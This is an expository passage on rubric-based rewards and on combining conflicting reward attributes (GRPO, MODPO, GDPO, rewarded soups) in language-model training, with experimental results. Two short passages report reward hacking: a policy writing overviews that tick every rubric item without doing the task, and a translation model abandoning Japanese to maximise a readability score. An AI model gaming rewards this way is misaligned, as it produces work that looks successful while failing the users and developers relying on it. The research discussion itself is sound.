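A rubric assumes that a judge can answer yes or no for each criterion, but not that the whole response is either good or bad. B can get a middling reward, and two responses that meet the same criteria tie. A writer can often make a criterion specific enough for a judge to answer yes or no.

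In a variant called implicit aggregation, the judge sees the criteria and their importance but gives the whole response one rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than adding up weighted scores and produced the best results in the paper. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune. A judge rating the whole response can notice that E's good explanation does not make up for a wrong answer.

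To measure the gains, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Implicit aggregation did up to 31% better than a plain 1-to-10 rating on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative improvements. Another experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

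| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One rating | 23.9% |
| One rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric made without a reference answer scored only 0.3 points higher than a single rating from a judge shown one, although Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric method significantly better. HealthBench also favors this kind of training because it grades responses with rubrics, and the main experiments used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, as judge in training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy learned something more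 general.

Rubrics can work alongside automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that got better results by using checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones than by using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### How rubrics fail

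Gunjal and colleagues found that the policy did worse when they used the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as "the response is concise", than when they used criteria written for each prompt. A generic list misses what a particular question requires and the mistakes people typically make on it. HelpSteer2's five attributes are also the same for every prompt, so they may have the same weakness.

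A policy can also learn to satisfy the criteria without doing the task. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a list of requirements for each instruction. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview can mention every required point, so a judge may tick every item. Earlier work had a similar problem and added three fixed instructions to the criteria for every prompt.

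Better criteria can make it harder for a bad response to score well. The team wanted each requirement to be objective, so that a judge could verify it, and to concern only one aspect of quality. Vague requirements are easier to satisfy by accident, and the paper cites evidence that rewarding a bad response often does more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one. The team compared two ways of writing the lists of requirements. Requirements were more natural when the model writing them saw only the instruction, but more objective and more clearly limited to one aspect when it also saw candidate responses. The second method produced better lists overall.

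Dividing by the total weight also loses some information about the size of differences. Every prompt gets a maximum reward of 1, whether the rubric concerns a dangerous medical error or the style of a greeting, so the rewards don't reflect which prompts matter more. Whitfill and Slocum showed that choices lack this information too.

The training algorithm can also discard differences between responses to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in their case, and compares their rewards. In its usual form, GRPO measures how many standard deviations each reward is from the group's average. If 15 responses score 1.0 and one scores 0.9 because it misses an optional detail, that response is 3.9 standard deviations below the average. If it scores 0 because everything in it is wrong, it is still 3.9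 standard deviations below, so training discourages it equally strongly in both cases.

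## Combining attributes that disagree

Reinforcement learning needs one reward for each response, and DPO needs one preferred response in each pair, so developers who score attributes separately have to combine the scores at some point. Any sensible method ranks a response first if it is better on every attribute, but when each response is better on some attributes, the ranking depends on the method.

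### Where the preference flips

Suppose response P scores 4 on correctness and 2 on brevity, and response Q scores 3 and 4. A weighted sum gives correctness a weight of $w$ and brevity a weight of $1-w$:

$$P: \; 4w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 2w \qquad\qquad Q: \; 3w + 4(1-w) = 4 - w$$

The totals are equal at $w = 2/3$. P has the higher total above that weight, and Q below it. Two annotators with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 could agree on all four scores and still choose different responses, and the record would show only that they disagreed. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists this ambiguity as a drawback of plain choices.

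Good/bad labels also depend on the weights. If a total of at least 3.2 counts as good, only Q is good when $w$ is below 0.6, both are good when $w$ is from 0.6 to 0.8, and only P is good when $w$ is above 0.8. Someone who labels P good and Q bad has therefore chosen a weight above 0.8, probably without realizing it.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this standard definition in *GPDPO* and point out that, under it, a gain on one attribute never makes up for a loss on another. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. The options can be responses, or whole models compared by their average scores.

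A weighted sum with positive weights always picks an option on the Pareto front, but it cannot reach all of them. Here are four responses with their totals at three weights:

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Total, $w = 0.2$ | Total, $w = 0.5$ | Total, $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| G | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| H | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| J | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

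F, G and H all dominate J. Nothing dominates H, because F is worse on brevity and G is worse on correctness. But H never has the highest weighted total, because F or G always has a total of at least 2.5. A developer who wants at least 2 on both attributes would pick H, but can't express that requirement through any choice of weights.

A policy that gives F half the time and G half the time averages 2.5 on both attributes, which beats H, so missing H does no harm if only averages matter. But each user gets a single response, which is either long-winded or mostly wrong.

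### What each way of combining scores assumes

| Method | Example | Winner | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Equal weights | Q | A point of correctness is worth the same at every level and for every prompt |
| Minimum standard | Correctness of at least 4, then brevity | P | Nothing makes up for falling below the standard |
| Weights set by the prompt | $w = 0.9$ for a medical question | P | Everyone who sends this prompt wants the same balance |
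| Weights chosen by the user | $w = 0.5$ | Q | Users know what they want and may have it |

Zhang and colleagues average their predicted attribute scores with fixed, equal weights. Setting a minimum standard also involves a choice, though it may look more neutral than setting weights. If the standard for correctness is 3 instead of 4, both responses pass and Q wins on brevity. ArmoRM's gate sets the weights based on the prompt. It learns to do this from preference pairs, so if annotators disagreed about the balance, it learns some compromise between them. Letting users choose the weights avoids this compromise, but a developer probably wouldn't let them set the weight on safety to zero.

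### Training for more than one balance

If users are to choose the weights, developers need a policy for each balance or one policy that can adjust. The simplest extension of DPO, loss weighting, adds up a DPO loss for each attribute. Suppose P wins on correctness and Q on brevity, and let $\Delta_\theta$ be P's implicit reward minus Q's. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -w \log \sigma(\Delta_\theta) - (1-w) \log \sigma(-\Delta_\theta)$$

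The sum of the two losses is the soft-label loss with $p = w$, so it has a finite target, and equal weights treat the pair as a tie. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two losses as exact opposites that pull the policy in contradictory directions, but the fault lies in the target, which ignores the size of the differences. At $w = 0.6$, the weighted sum of the scores favors Q, by 3.4 to 3.2, but loss weighting trains the policy to favor P because it counts a one-point lead in correctness and a two-point lead in brevity as one win each.

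Multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, does use the size of the differences on all attributes but one. It first trains a reward model for each of the others, here brevity. It then assumes that the policy's implicit reward is the weighted sum of both rewards, and solves for the correctness reward. If $\Delta_b$ is the difference in brevity reward between the more correct response and the other one, the loss is

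$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta_\theta - (1-w)\,\Delta_b}{w}\right)$$

This is a margin loss, similar to the one in Rating DPO. For P and Q, $\Delta_b$ is −2, so with equal weights the initial push towards P is 0.24, compared with 1.76 if P were also briefer by two points. If 73% of annotators find P more correct, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, the average loss is lowest at $\Delta_\theta = -0.5$, so the policy correctly learns to favor Q. But with a single recorded judgment, the loss keeps pushing towards P, though more weakly.

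MODPO needs a new training run for every set of weights. Rewarded soups need only one run per attribute. Developers train one model for correctness and another for brevity, and then average their parameters:

$$\theta = w\,\theta_{\text{correctness}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{brevity}}$$

Two training runs are thus enough to produce a model for every $w$. The method assumes that averaging the two models' parameters gives a model whose behavior is a compromise between theirs. This is plausible if both started from the same model and training changed them only a little.

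Li and colleagues compared these methods at several weights on two datasets. MODPO generally did better than loss weighting and the DPO version of soups. A method that keeps the separate models and combines their predictions for each token did better than all three, but it has to run every model to generate text.

A third approach trains one policy that takes the desired scores as part of its input. Rewards-in-Context, controllable preference optimization and the earlier SteerLM all work this way. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how controllable preference optimization adds special tokens for the score wanted on each objective. Users specify scores instead of weights, so they can ask for 2 on both attributes and get a response like H, which no weighted sum would select. They can also ask for combinations that the policy had few or no examples of in training,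 such as a complete proof in one sentence, and the method doesn't determine which score should then be lowered.

### How scale sets the weights

Developers often add up rewards with equal weights and assume that each then has equal influence. But GRPO compares the responses in a group by their total reward, so an attribute that varies more has more influence on which responses win. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure this influence by the correlation between one reward $R_i$ and the advantage, the normalized total that GRPO trains on. In a large group it is

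$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\, \sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training would almost ignore the first reward, although both have a weight of 1.

This can happen even when two rewards have similar ranges. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. A Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it paraphrased the source in simple English and scored 0.99 for readability.

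Their remedy is to normalize each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A = \sum_k \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_k)}$$

Unrelated rewards then have equal influence, whatever their scales. With this change, the trained Llama model's translations beat the original model's in 68.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, up from 35.6% with ordinary GRPO. The win rate also rose for the other two models trained on Japanese, from 66.0% to 76.8% and from 53.0% to 88.8%.

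### GDPO and its experiments

The best-known version of this idea in 2026 was *GDPO*, from NVIDIA (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). It normalizes each reward separately, takes their weighted sum, and then normalizes the sums over the whole training batch. The researchers were less concerned with scale than with the fact that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and a group of two responses. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second response earns both rewards. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

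*BalCapRL* (2026) argues that GRPO cannot distinguish two responses with the same weighted total reward, even if their individual rewards differ. This is a fault only if the weights are wrong, since responses with equal totals are supposed to be equally good.

Separate normalization also discards information. In a group that contains only P and Q, P gets 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for brevity, Q gets the reverse, and both totals are zero. With equal weights, any trade-off in a group of two produces the same tie, even if one response contains a dangerous error and the other is one word too long. The effective weights depend on how much each reward varies within the group instead of on the reward scales.

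Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must call the right function in the right format, and on mathematics and code with a limit of 4,000 tokens. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition. In the last two rows, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct.

| Model and task | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
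| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME, length conditional on correctness | Accuracy | 55.4% | 53.3% | 57.7% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. GDPO did better than GRPO in every row. With the plain length reward, though, both methods lost accuracy on AIME, because keeping responses short was the easier goal and the models learned it first. On code with two rewards, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about the same, and GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

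Changing the weights did little to protect accuracy. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, as the last rows show, and changes in the weight then had the expected effect. This conditional reward makes correctness a minimum standard, so brevity has no value in a wrong answer. That is easier to justify than any particular trade-off between brevity and correctness.

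Other teams have found smaller gains from GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models of four sizes to write code, using seven rewards. GDPO's average scores on four benchmarks were within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at 7 billion parameters. Their own method did better at every size, scoring 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO, although it leaves the balance between attributes unchanged and changes only the number that GRPO divides the total reward by. In tool-calling tests by Xu and colleagues, GDPO was 0.5 to 1.3 points more accurate than GRPO in three settings and 1.8 points less accurate in the fourth. These were single runs on 597 questions, with a sampling error of about two points.

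*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports failures with four variants of per-reward normalization. It concludes that normalizing every reward diluted the signal for correctness, and advises counting other rewards only when the answer is correct. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five rewards. Both criticisms apply to any sum of rewards without minimum standards, however well the rewards are scaled.

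### How training fares on trade-off pairs

The share of trade-off pairs depends on the attributes. Li and colleagues found that they made up 11.9% of HelpSteer's pairs when three attributes were considered and 17.9% when five were. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, the more helpful response was the less harmless one in 53.8% of pairs. The share also depends on what a developer considers good. Li and colleagues treat verbosity as a merit, whereas Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, treat length as a drawback and find that the more helpful response is the longer one in 57% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

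To measure the effect on training, Li and colleagues built datasets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were trade-off pairs, and trained policies for two attributes with MODPO and with soups. The policies scored lower on both attributes as the share of trade-off pairs rose. At 90%, the soups were hardly better than the model before training. This is expected, because the two models in a soup learn opposite preferences on these pairs, and averaging their parameters largely cancels what they learned.

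Having fewer trade-off pairs also had a drawback, since changing the weights then made less difference to the policy. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because the data had become less varied. A simpler explanation is that with two attributes and no trade-off pairs, both attributes have the same labels. The two models in a soup then learn the same thing, so no mixture of them can favor one attribute over the other.

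Liu and Yan kept all the pairs but varied the weight of pairs whose preferred response does worse on a separate criterion. For HelpSteer2, the criterion was length. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, annotation favored the more detailed explanation, and the criterion was whether the answer was correct. The table shows the policy's average probability of picking the preferred response from each pair, and how training changed the expected length of its picks (HelpSteer2) or the share of them with wrong answers (GSM8K).

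| Average weight of trade-off pairs | HelpSteer2, preferred response | HelpSteer2, length in characters | GSM8K, preferred response | GSM8K, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.4% | – | 35.1% | – |
| 0 (left out) | 48.9% | −46 | 35.8% | −13.8 points |
| 0.3 | 53.2% | −30 | 42.3% | +1.6 points |
| 0.7 | 56.0% | −5 | 44.3% | +4.1 points |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 56.6% | +20 | 45.3% | +5.9 points |

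Leaving out the trade-off pairs kept only 31% of DPO's gain on HelpSteer2 and 7% on GSM8K. Giving them a weight of 0.3 kept about 70% on both. But these gains are measured partly on trade-off pairs, so a policy that never trained on them was bound to score worse. In GSM8K, the preferred response is wrong in 71% of pairs, and a developer would not want the policy to learn to prefer it.

To choose the weight in advance, Liu and Yan divide the total improvement on the criterion across the other pairs by the total loss across the trade-off pairs. For example, suppose the goal is shorter responses. If the preferred response is 120 characters shorter on average in 40% of pairs and 100 characters longer in the other 60%, the ratio is $(0.4 \times 120)/(0.6 \times 100) = 0.8$. They predict that DPO will make the criterion worse when the ratio is below 1, and the prediction was right for all six datasets.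 They also use the ratio as the average weight for the trade-off pairs. On HelpSteer2 it was 0.71, close to the 0.76 at which length stopped changing, but on another dataset it was 0.80, although the right value was about 0.50.

The full method also adjusts a margin during training. It raised the probability of the preferred HelpSteer2 response to 64.0% and increased response length by 18.7 characters. Under ordinary DPO, the probability was 56.6%, but the paper gives two figures for the increase in length, 20 characters in one experiment and 59 in another. The full method's increase is only slightly smaller than the first figure.

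GD²PO, a reinforcement learning method, ignores any response that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. Xu and colleagues found that 23 to 27% of the ignored responses made exactly the right tool calls, and that 87 to 88% dominated another response in the group or were dominated by one. Their method, GPDPO, adds a DPO-like loss for these pairs. It raised accuracy over GD²PO by 0.8 to 2.5 points in four settings.

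One of their tests compares the two kinds of pairs fairly directly. Ordering responses by total reward instead of by dominance brought trade-off pairs into the added loss, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, slightly below GD²PO's 62.5%. The drop is surprising because correctness ranged over six points and length over only one, so the total should nearly always have favored the more correct response. Each method was run only once, so chance may account for much of the difference.

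### Responses that improve on both

Li and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off. For each conflicted pair, they look for a third response that beats both originals on every attribute. They train one policy per attribute, then use mixtures of these policies to write new responses, review them for flaws and revise them. They keep a response only if the policies' implicit rewards rate it above both originals, then use DPO to train the model to prefer it over each original.

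On BeaverTails, this raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the average harmlessness reward by 3.0 over the baselines. But the new responses did not always meet their definition. Outside reward models scored them far higher than the originals on harmlessness, but 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the more helpful original. On HelpSteer, the new responses were 6% better on correctness and 27% better on verbosity, but those two goals are easy to combine because a longer answer can include more correct facts.

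Such a response exists only if the original responses could be improved on one attribute without getting worse on another. Someone could probably write an answer that is as correct as P and as brief as Q, but no answer to a request for dangerous instructions can be both fully helpful and harmless.

### Whether to leave conflicted pairs out

Leaving out pairs whose attributes conflict is easiest to justify when the conflict is a mistake. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) attributes conflicts mainly to poor data quality rather than real trade-offs. This is plausible for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, which nearly always agree in HelpSteer2, so a disagreement may well be a scoring error. It is much less plausible for helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict in more than half of the BeaverTails pairs.

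If the trade-off is real, only trade-off pairs can show how to weight the attributes. A dominant response wins at every positive weight, so preferring it gives no information about the weights. Preferring P to Q shows that correctness has a weight above 0.67. If the same annotator prefers Q to a response that scores 4 on correctness and 0 on brevity, the weight is below 0.8. Together, the two choices place the weight between 0.67 and 0.8. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) also considers conflicting examples especially informative. It trains a model on two opposing answers to the same prompt and states in the input which preference each answer satisfies, so the two no longer contradict each other.

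The decision therefore depends on where the weights should come from. A developer who has already set the weights, or a minimum standard, can order every pair using the attribute scores, and annotators' overall choices on trade-off pairs would only bring in other people's weights. A developer who wants to learn the weights from annotators has to keep these pairs and should collect several judgments of each, because a single judgment would hide any disagreement about how to weigh the attributes.
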